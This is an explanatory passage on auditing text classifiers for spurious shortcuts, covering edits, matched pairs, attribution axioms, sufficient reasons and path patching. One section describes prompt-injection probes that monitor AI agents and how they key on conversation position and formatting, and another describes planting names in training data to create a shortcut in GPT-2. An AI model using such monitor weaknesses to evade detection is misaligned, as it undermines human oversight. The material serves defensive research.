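Some edits also changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 had kept the label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. Some had softened "never" to "rarely", which weakens a contradiction. If a tenth of the edits changed the label, and a sound classifier lowered its probability by 60 points each time, the average shift would be 6 points even though the classifier used no shortcut. Label changes probably aren't the main explanation for the patterns that only BERT used, because RoBERTa should have reacted to them too. An auditor can check for this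 problem by also making edits of similar size that leave the pattern in place.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure on the toxicity labels in CivilComments. Six of its ten patterns contained names of demographic groups, and together they covered six of the eight groups marked in the collection, missing only "male" and "female". The ten single words most associated with toxicity were all insults and included none of the eight groups, though a longer list might have included some. Insults are part of what toxicity means, so either a sound classifier or one that treats any mention of a religion as a warning sign could have produced this list.

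The procedure confirmed all ten toxicity patterns on both models, with shifts of 24 to 67 points. But when a comment contained several patterns, the edit removed them together, so each shift is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. When the edits removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten were still confirmed on BERT.

### What "none" means for sentiment

The procedure confirmed none of the patterns found in two collections of film reviews. Most were lists of words such as "superb" and "excellent", or "stupid" and "crap". There were enough examples to test 13 patterns on BERT, and the average shift was under 1 point on both collections. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the sentiment that the label records. They also say the result shows that the model has learned to ignore these words.

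The test can't show whether BERT reads the review as a whole or adds up sentiment words, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment. Suppose a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only single words, gives both "terrible" and "dreadful" a weight of −2. Changing "a terrible film" to "a dreadful film" removes "terrible" but leaves the score and label unchanged. The test does show that BERT doesn't need one particular word when the rest of the review carries the same sentiment.

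The toxicity results make the claim harder to accept. Words such as "idiot" and "stupid" signal toxicity much as "terrible" signals a bad review, yet removing them produced the largest shift of any pattern, 66 to 67 points. The classifiers may depend more on insults than on sentiment words. The edits may also have differed, since a writer can easily replace "terrible" with another harsh word, while a comment without its insults may be barely toxic.

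A result of "none confirmed" has a clear meaning only for a cue unrelated to the label, such as a footer or a director's name. For words that carry the meaning of the class, the auditor needs messages that contain the word but have a different meaning, such as "not a terrible film".

### Why one edit at a time can miss reliance

Removing a single cue also understates its influence when the message contains others. Suppose a filter's starting value is −2 and each of several cues adds 2 to the log-odds:

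| Cues in the message | Scam probability | After removing one cue | After removing all cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 11.9% |

In a message with four cues, removing one lowers the probability by less than 2 points, so that cue would fail the 3-point test above even though it has the same weight in every row. Measuring the change in log-odds fixes this problem, but it doesn't help when either of two words is enough on its own.

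*Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty for methods that sort words by their causal effect on sentiment. When several words in a sentence affect its sentiment, the measured effects become much smaller, so genuine words are harder to distinguish from spurious ones. The paper proposes two other quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a sentence with the word would lose its sentiment if the word were absent. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a sentence without the word would gain the sentiment if the word were present.

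An auditor can apply both ideas by removing the word from messages the classifier flags and adding it to messages it passes. In the example, adding one cue to a message with none raises the scam probability from 11.9% to 50%, even if the cue hardly matters in messages that contain four cues. The auditor should also remove all the suspected cues together. If that lowers the score a lot but removing each one alone doesn't, the classifier depends on the group.

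Zhang and colleagues tested sufficiency on a larger scale. They found phrases that often appeared with a particular prediction and inserted each one into texts that the classifier had scored close to 50%. They kept a phrase as a rule if the average probability of its label rose above 70%. For example, a BERT classifier of film reviews tended to predict negative when a text contained "because he's". On one sentiment dataset, only 17 of 67 candidate phrases passed the test.

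The test is fairly easy to pass, because a phrase needs to add only about 0.85 to the log-odds of an undecided text. A phrase that only just passes might not change the classification of a clearly positive review. Many of the combined texts were also ungrammatical, which may have partly affected the classifier's output.

### Matched pairs

A counterfactual edit should leave the classifier's answer unchanged. The two texts in a matched pair differ only in the property the classifier is meant to detect, so they should get different answers. Matched pairs are especially useful when the suspected cue isn't a word, because ranked word lists can't show cues such as length or position.

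In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (October 2026), Kale and Vishwanath examined probes that monitor AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail and web browsers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. The probes are meant to detect these injections from the agent's internal activations and pass suspicious cases to a slower check.

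The data came from AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, office, chat and travel applications. In the usual test, the positive examples are moments when an agent has just read injected text. The negative examples are other moments in the same attacked conversations, so they tend to come earlier or later and follow shorter texts.

The study measures performance mainly by AUROC, another name for AUC. If two attacks score 3 and 1 and two harmless cases score 2 and 0, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

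Kale and Vishwanath first trained a logistic regression that saw none of the conversation's words and none of the model's activations. It used seven numbers:

- the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message was a tool output;
- the lengths of the whole prompt, of the latest tool output, and of all tool outputs together.

These seven numbers gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86 in familiar applications. A probe could therefore pass the usual test without detecting injections.

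The researchers then compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. The seven numbers fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. They stayed above 0.5 probably because injected text makes the tool output longer. The probes did better, with a median of 0.87 in familiar applications, so they had learned something about injections. But at the default threshold they flagged a median of 80% of clean twins. They also flagged 98% of look-alikes, which are harmless notices in the same formatting as the attack. The AUROC can be good despite so many false alarms because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold.

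Adding clean twins and look-alikes to the training data removed most of the false alarms. The table gives medians over six models, all in familiar applications and with the same type of classifier.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| With clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
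| With clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

Each addition mainly removed the shortcut it targeted. More clean data from other positions helped much less than clean twins, so the matching matters as well as the amount. Across the six models, the full set of additions, which also included attacks without formatting, cut false alarms on clean twins from 41–80% to 4–27%.

The same additions helped a bag-of-words classifier that read only the latest tool output. In familiar applications, it flagged 81% of look-alikes after standard training and 4% after training with the matched data. Its input didn't include the position in the conversation, but it had still learned the formatting.

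Despite this improvement, the retrained probe did worse than the standard probe in two of three comparisons on applications outside the training data. At the default threshold, it flagged only 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. With a threshold set on the new application's normal traffic, it caught a median of 74% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, compared with 87% for the standard probe. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, the retrained probe caught 82% and the standard probe 80%.

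Matched pairs control only for the differences their builder thought of. AgentDojo reuses one attacker account in each application, so the account name appears in attacks but never in their clean twins. A probe could recognise that name instead of the injection. The retrained probe still reached an AUROC of 0.92 against clean twins in new applications, which share no accounts with the training data, so the name can't explain all of its success. The look-alikes also worked less well outside the training format. The retrained probe flagged 49% of harmless notices in familiar applications but two other formats.

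### Which test to run first

Editing messages is usually the test that takes the least work, because it needs only the finished classifier and some messages. The auditor collects about 120 different messages that contain the suspicious word, including some where it points to the wrong class. The auditor then makes three separate edits to each message: one that removes the word, one that also removes the words that tend to occur with it, and a control edit that removes neither. The auditor records how much each edit changes the log-odds and checks a sample of the edited messages by hand to make sure their labels are still correct. Adding the word to messages without it tests for effects that other cues hide. If none of these changes shifts the score more than the control edits do, the word probably has little influence on messages of this kind.

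Matched pairs take more work, since someone has to find or write two messages that differ in their correct label and little else. They are worth it when the edits show that the classifier relies on a cue, because they test whether it can still detect the right property when the cue is the same in both messages. They are also the better choice if a classifier given only length, dates or position does well on the test data.

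Retraining without the word usually comes last because it needs the training data and the original settings, and it produces a new classifier. For a small bag-of-words model it takes only seconds, so an auditor who has the data may want to do it before writing any pairs. The auditor should also remove words that tend to appear with the suspicious word, or the new classifier will shift its weight to them. Accuracy on the ordinary test set is hard to interpret after retraining. It may barely change because many other words carry the same signal, as in Verma's fake-news collection, or fall because the word was cancelling noise, as "unsubscribe" was. The auditor should instead compare the old and new classifiers on messages where the word points to the wrong class, because those are the messages a harmful shortcut would cause the classifier to get wrong.

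## What formal interpretability methods add and where they stop

Edits and matched pairs show how a classifier responds to the messages an auditor tried. Formal methods come with proofs, which may cover every message the classifier could receive, but often don't prove quite what the auditor wants to know.

### What the attribution axioms guarantee

In this field, an axiom is a rule that an attribution method must obey for every classifier and message. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned to axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) because every experiment they could think of failed to separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the classifier. They designed Integrated Gradients to satisfy their axioms. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, satisfy an overlapping set of axioms.

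| Axiom | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (local accuracy in SHAP) | Attributions add up to the message's score minus the baseline's score | How to divide the total among the words |
| Dummy, or sensitivity (b) | A word that can never change the score gets zero | Whether a word with zero attribution has an effect |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give every input the same score get the same attributions | How far attributions differ between networks that are merely equally accurate |
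| Linearity | If a score is a weighted sum of two other classifiers' scores, so are its attributions | How words interact within one classifier |
| Symmetry | Two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions | How to treat inputs with different roles |
| Missingness | An input marked as missing gets zero | Whether a word's absence affects the class |
| Consistency | If a classifier changes so that a word adds at least as much as before in every context, its attribution doesn't fall | What happens if the word adds more in some contexts and less in others |

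Sundararajan and colleagues also require sensitivity (a), which means that if a message differs from the baseline in one input and gets a different score, that input must get a non-zero attribution. Any method that satisfies completeness also satisfies sensitivity (a). Gradient times input violates sensitivity (a) when the score has levelled off.

Axioms can single out one method. Path methods add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the message. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from economics showing that only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and linearity together. They prove that the straight path, which Integrated Gradients uses, is the only single path that also satisfies symmetry. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) both prove that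 Shapley values are the only attributions with local accuracy, missingness and consistency.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can each be proved unique because each proof first restricts the candidate methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proofs for Integrated Gradients fix the class of methods and the integration path in advance. The proof for Shapley values assumes a rule for what replaces an absent word.

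Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a simple function. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two numbers, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the message, so the score rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the first number with the whole rise, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from the baseline to the message. Shapley values credit each number with half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

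The example also shows why a zero attribution doesn't prove that a classifier ignores a cue. Integrated Gradients assigns the second number an attribution of zero, yet changing that number to 0 would lower the score to 0. The dummy axiom guarantees only that an input with a non-zero attribution, if computed exactly, can affect the score for at least some input values. That is a weak conclusion for a neural classifier, which probably responds at least slightly to almost every word. Sampled Shapley values don't prove even that, because sampling error can produce a non-zero attribution.

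The axioms also do not predict which method will find a shortcut. The gradient norm violates completeness, but it did better than Integrated Gradients in the planted-word tests on BERT.

A non-zero attribution also doesn't show that a word is associated with either class. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations can all assign importance to variables that have no statistical association with the label. "Unsubscribe" is such a variable. Its weight only cancelled the effect of "free" in newsletter footers.

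### Facts that fix the class

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about which words are present in or absent from a message that guarantees its class, whatever the other words are. The reason is minimal if dropping any one fact would break the guarantee. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) showed how to find such reasons quickly for naive Bayes and other linear classifiers. Earlier exact algorithms for naive Bayes could need exponential time and memory.

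Suppose a scam filter has a starting value (intercept) of −1 and weights of +3 for "prize", +1 for "claim" and −3 for "meeting". It records only whether each word is present, and classifies a message as a scam if the score is above 0. A message contains "prize" and "claim" but not "meeting", so its score is −1 + 3 + 1 = 3.

The method first computes the lowest score possible if all three facts were free to change, which is −1 + 0 + 0 − 3 = −4. Holding a fact fixed raises this lowest score by the difference between the word's current contribution and its lowest possible contribution.

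| Fact | Contribution now | Worst contribution | Gain from fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" present | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| "meeting" absent | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| "claim" present | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The method then fixes facts in order of gain until the worst score is above 0. Fixing the presence of "prize" raises the worst score to −1, and fixing the absence of "meeting" raises it to 2. These two facts guarantee the scam label with or without "claim".

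No other pair guarantees the scam label. If "prize" and "claim" are present, adding "meeting" brings the score to exactly 0, which counts as ordinary. If "claim" is present and "meeting" is absent, removing "prize" also gives 0. "Prize present, meeting absent" is therefore the only minimal reason. If the filter counted a score of 0 as a scam, all three pairs would be minimal reasons, so an auditor needs to know how the software classifies a score of 0.

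A list of the message's top scam words would show "prize" and "claim". The label doesn't depend on one of those words, but it does depend on the absence of another word, which the list would leave out. SHAP with a set of background messages can give an absent word a non-zero value, but an auditor who prints only the words in the message would still miss it.

Taking the largest gains first always finds a smallest reason, because no other set of the same size can raise the worst score further. Most of the computation is sorting the gains. Marques-Silva and colleagues also give an algorithm that lists all the minimal reasons without a long search between one and the next.

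Changing the class ratio can change the sufficient reason even if only the intercept changes. Going from equal classes to ten ordinary messages per scam would lower the example's intercept by 2.3. The message would still be classified as a scam, with a score of 0.7, but its only sufficient reason would contain all three facts.

The guarantee is harder to use with a full vocabulary. Suppose a message scores 3 and contains none of the filter's 1,000 other words, each of which has a weight of −0.1. Adding 30 of them would change the class. A sufficient reason must therefore include the absence of at least 971 of these words, even if it also fixes every word in the message. Nobody could learn much from such a list, and most of its entries matter only for messages that nobody would write.

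An auditor can get a more useful guarantee by limiting the number of added words. Adding any 20 of these words lowers the score by at most 2, so the words already in the message are enough to keep it classified as a scam. If the filter counts repeated words, the auditor also has to limit how often each word may occur, because otherwise the score could fall without limit.

The method is fast only because the score is a sum. In a neural classifier, the worst contribution of one word depends on the other words, so sorting isn't enough. Marques-Silva and colleagues cite earlier work that applies exact methods to neural networks, but note that formal guarantees usually require more computation.

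### Rules that hold most of the time

Anchors, a later method by the creators of LIME, looks for a similar set of facts but allows some exceptions. It samples altered versions of a message that keep the chosen words and measures how often the classifier gives the same answer. This share is called precision, and Anchors searches for a set of words whose precision is above a chosen threshold, such as 95%, with high statistical confidence. It only needs to run the classifier, so it works for neural networks too.

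In the example, the classifier labels any message with "prize" a scam unless it also contains "meeting". For this same classifier, the precision of the rule "prize present" depends on how messages are sampled. If 3% of the sampled messages contain "meeting", the rule has a precision of 97% and passes a 95% threshold. If 10% contain it, the rule fails. If the sampler only deletes or masks words, "meeting" never appears and the rule's precision is 100%.

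Marques-Silva and colleagues classify Anchors as a heuristic without formal guarantees. This is fair if a guarantee must cover every message, but a statistical guarantee is still useful if the samples resemble real mail. For a single rule chosen in advance, 59 independent samples are enough for 95% confidence that the precision is at least 95%, provided the classifier gives all of them the same class as the original message. A search over many rules needs more samples because some rules will pass by luck.

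Duplicate texts and class sizes can affect a rule's measured precision through the sampler. If the sampler draws replacement words from a collection with 400 copies of one scam message, the precision partly measures how well the rule works on that message's wording.

### What complete attributions can't distinguish

An auditor usually wants to know what would happen if a word were missing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that any attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail to beat random guessing on such questions about a model's behavior, including whether the model relies on a spurious feature.

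Adding two classifiers to the earlier "prize" and "winner" example shows how this kind of failure can arise, though the example is much simpler than the theorem. All three classifiers give log-odds of −2 with neither word and +3 with both, but they differ when only one is present.

| Classifier | Log-odds with one word | Attribution of each word | Change from deleting one word |
|---|---|---|---|
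| Either word is enough | +3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| The words add up | +0.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Both words are necessary | −2 | 2.5 | −5 |

Completeness requires the two attributions to add up to 5, and symmetry requires them to be equal. Any method that obeys both axioms must therefore give the same answer for all three classifiers.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the inputs can take many values and that the class of possible models is flexible enough, as neural networks easily are. It doesn't apply to linear models, because their attributions fully determine what deleting a word would do. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how often trained classifiers behave this way. The paper's experiments used tables and images, so they don't show how badly word attributions fail in practice.

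Bilodeau and colleagues also show that once users state exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can answer the question better than a complex attribution method. One run without "prize" would distinguish the three classifiers in the table. This supports using attributions to choose suspicious words, then editing the text to test them.

### Rankings that change after retraining

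The theorem in the 2026 preprint by Caraker and colleagues concerns rankings from several trained models. It uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a larger attribution.
- It is stable if it is the same for every trained model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.

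The theorem assumes that for some pair of correlated features, two models in the same class rank them in opposite orders. Suppose one newsgroup classifier gives "Posting" a larger attribution than "Host", and a retrained one does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one word above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. But a faithful ranking must put "Posting" first for the first model and "Host" first for the second, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

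The proof is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on its assumption. Caraker and colleagues argue that ordinary training satisfies this assumption whenever features are correlated and the training method treats them symmetrically. The exceptions include training methods that always produce the same model. For example, logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one best set of weights for a given training set, so the theorem does not apply unless the data or settings change.

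Their survey found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets, although the word pairs they tested on 20 Newsgroups were mostly stable. *Signal or noise?* also found instability in networks that classify electrocardiograms. Attributions had an average correlation of only 0.52 between networks trained with different random seeds. The study connects this to implementation invariance, but the result doesn't violate that axiom, because equally accurate networks needn't compute the same function.

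Caraker and colleagues, who are independent researchers, checked their main proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This makes an error in the logic very unlikely, but it can't confirm that the assumptions hold for a particular classifier. Caraker and colleagues describe their numerical bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. In their preprint, they also wrongly state that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both.

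Averaging attributions over many models and allowing ties makes the ranking more stable, but it no longer orders every word. This suits an auditor who wants to know what a training procedure tends to produce. For an audit of one filter already in use, faithfulness to that filter matters more than stability.

### Searching for a shortcut nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't know about. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background indicated one class. Because they used images, their study mostly provides context for a text audit.

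The four attribution methods tested usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image, even when the classifier didn't rely on it. For dog breeds, the attributions' average similarity to a map that marked only the tag was 0.71 to 0.88 for classifiers that used the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for those that didn't, where 1 is a perfect match. All four methods were poor at revealing reliance on the blur.

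Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Classifiers with a shortcut got a median rating of 4 without explanations. Among participants who weren't warned about possible shortcuts, the median was 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Among the groups that were warned, only one clearly rejected the faulty classifiers, with a median of 2. That group saw scores for concepts the researchers had named in advance, including the shortcut.

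*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different evaluation and argued that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all. But attributions can't reveal a cue that appears in none of the inspected messages.

### Tracing a shortcut inside the network

Edits can show that a name changes a prediction, but not which parts of the network carry the effect. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced such an effect through GPT-2 in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained the model to classify two-sentence extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They altered about 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the name of a "Good" actor into positive reviews or a "Bad" actor into negative ones.

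These few reviews were enough for the Bad actor's name to lower accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and for the Good actor's name to lower accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut name, the model misclassified every test review in which the name pointed to the wrong class.

To find the parts responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching on 200 positive reviews:

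1. Run the model on a review with the Bad actor's name and record the difference between the scores of the two labels.
2. Replace the name with a random one of the same gender and number of tokens, run the model again, and store its internal activations.
3. Run the original review once more, but replace the activation of one component with the stored one.
4. Measure how much the difference between the label scores changes. A large change means that the component carries part of the name's effect.

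Attention heads move information between token positions, and one of them, head 2 in layer 11, had the largest effect. Two heads in layer 10 had smaller effects. These heads attended more to the planted names than to random ones. A second round of patching traced their input mainly to feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and especially to the first feed-forward layer.

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the heads push the model toward a label before it has processed the whole review. "Before" refers to position in the text, since the heads are late in the network. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the information stored at the actor's name can't reflect anything that comes after it. If the heads use that information to push the model toward a label, their effect doesn't depend on the rest of the review.

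In the first of two further interventions to check this account, they ran reviews with a random name but inserted the Bad actor's activations along the route they had found. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so the route is important but other parts of the network contribute too.

They then switched off the heads. The average loss of accuracy from misleading names fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The Bad actor's name now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than a point, but the Good actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points.

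This is strong causal evidence because the researchers changed the components and observed the effect. It isn't a proof, since they tested one kind of shortcut in one small, old model on a particular set of reviews. No theorem rules out other routes through the model, and later heads can sometimes take over when earlier ones are turned off. To use path patching, the auditor must also already suspect a cue, because they have to know which name to replace.

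Eshuijs and colleagues used the result to build an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution, which scores words by the label information that such heads take from them. It separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME and better than Integrated Gradients. It needs one run per review, while LIME needs 3,000. They warn that it may mislead when a model reads the whole context, because the model can store its conclusion at a final full stop, and the method would then attribute the prediction to that full stop.

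### Choosing a method

None of the guarantees covers the quality of the training data. The word "valued" got its high weight from copies of one scam, but it could still be part of a provably sufficient reason, and the proof would be correct about the filter.

| Method | Question answered | Guarantee | Access needed | Cost | Exposure to class imbalance and low variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal list | Which words have the most influence? | None, though a bag-of-words model's weights are exact | Weights, labelled messages or a classifier to run, depending on the list | Seconds for a simple model, many runs per message for a network | High: accidental and copied words can reach the top |
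| Edits | Does changing this cue change the answer? | None, but a measured effect with a margin of error | Only the ability to run the classifier | About 120 messages per word, plus label checks | Lower if the test messages are varied, but the classifier may still have learned accidental cues |
| Axiomatic attributions | How does one message's score divide among its words? | The stated axioms, if the calculation is exact | Gradients for Integrated Gradients, only runs for SHAP | Typically 20 to 300 gradient calls, or hundreds of runs, per message | High when averaged into a list, and the background messages can add their own bias |
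| Sufficient reasons | Which facts fix the class whatever else changes? | Proof for every allowed message | All weights and the decision threshold | One sort per message for a linear model, much more for a network | The class ratio can change the reason, and copied words can be part of it |
| Internal tracing | Which components carry the cue's effect? | None, but causal evidence on the tested messages | Full access to the network's activations | One patched run per component and message, plus expert time | A route found on messages from one template may not hold for others |
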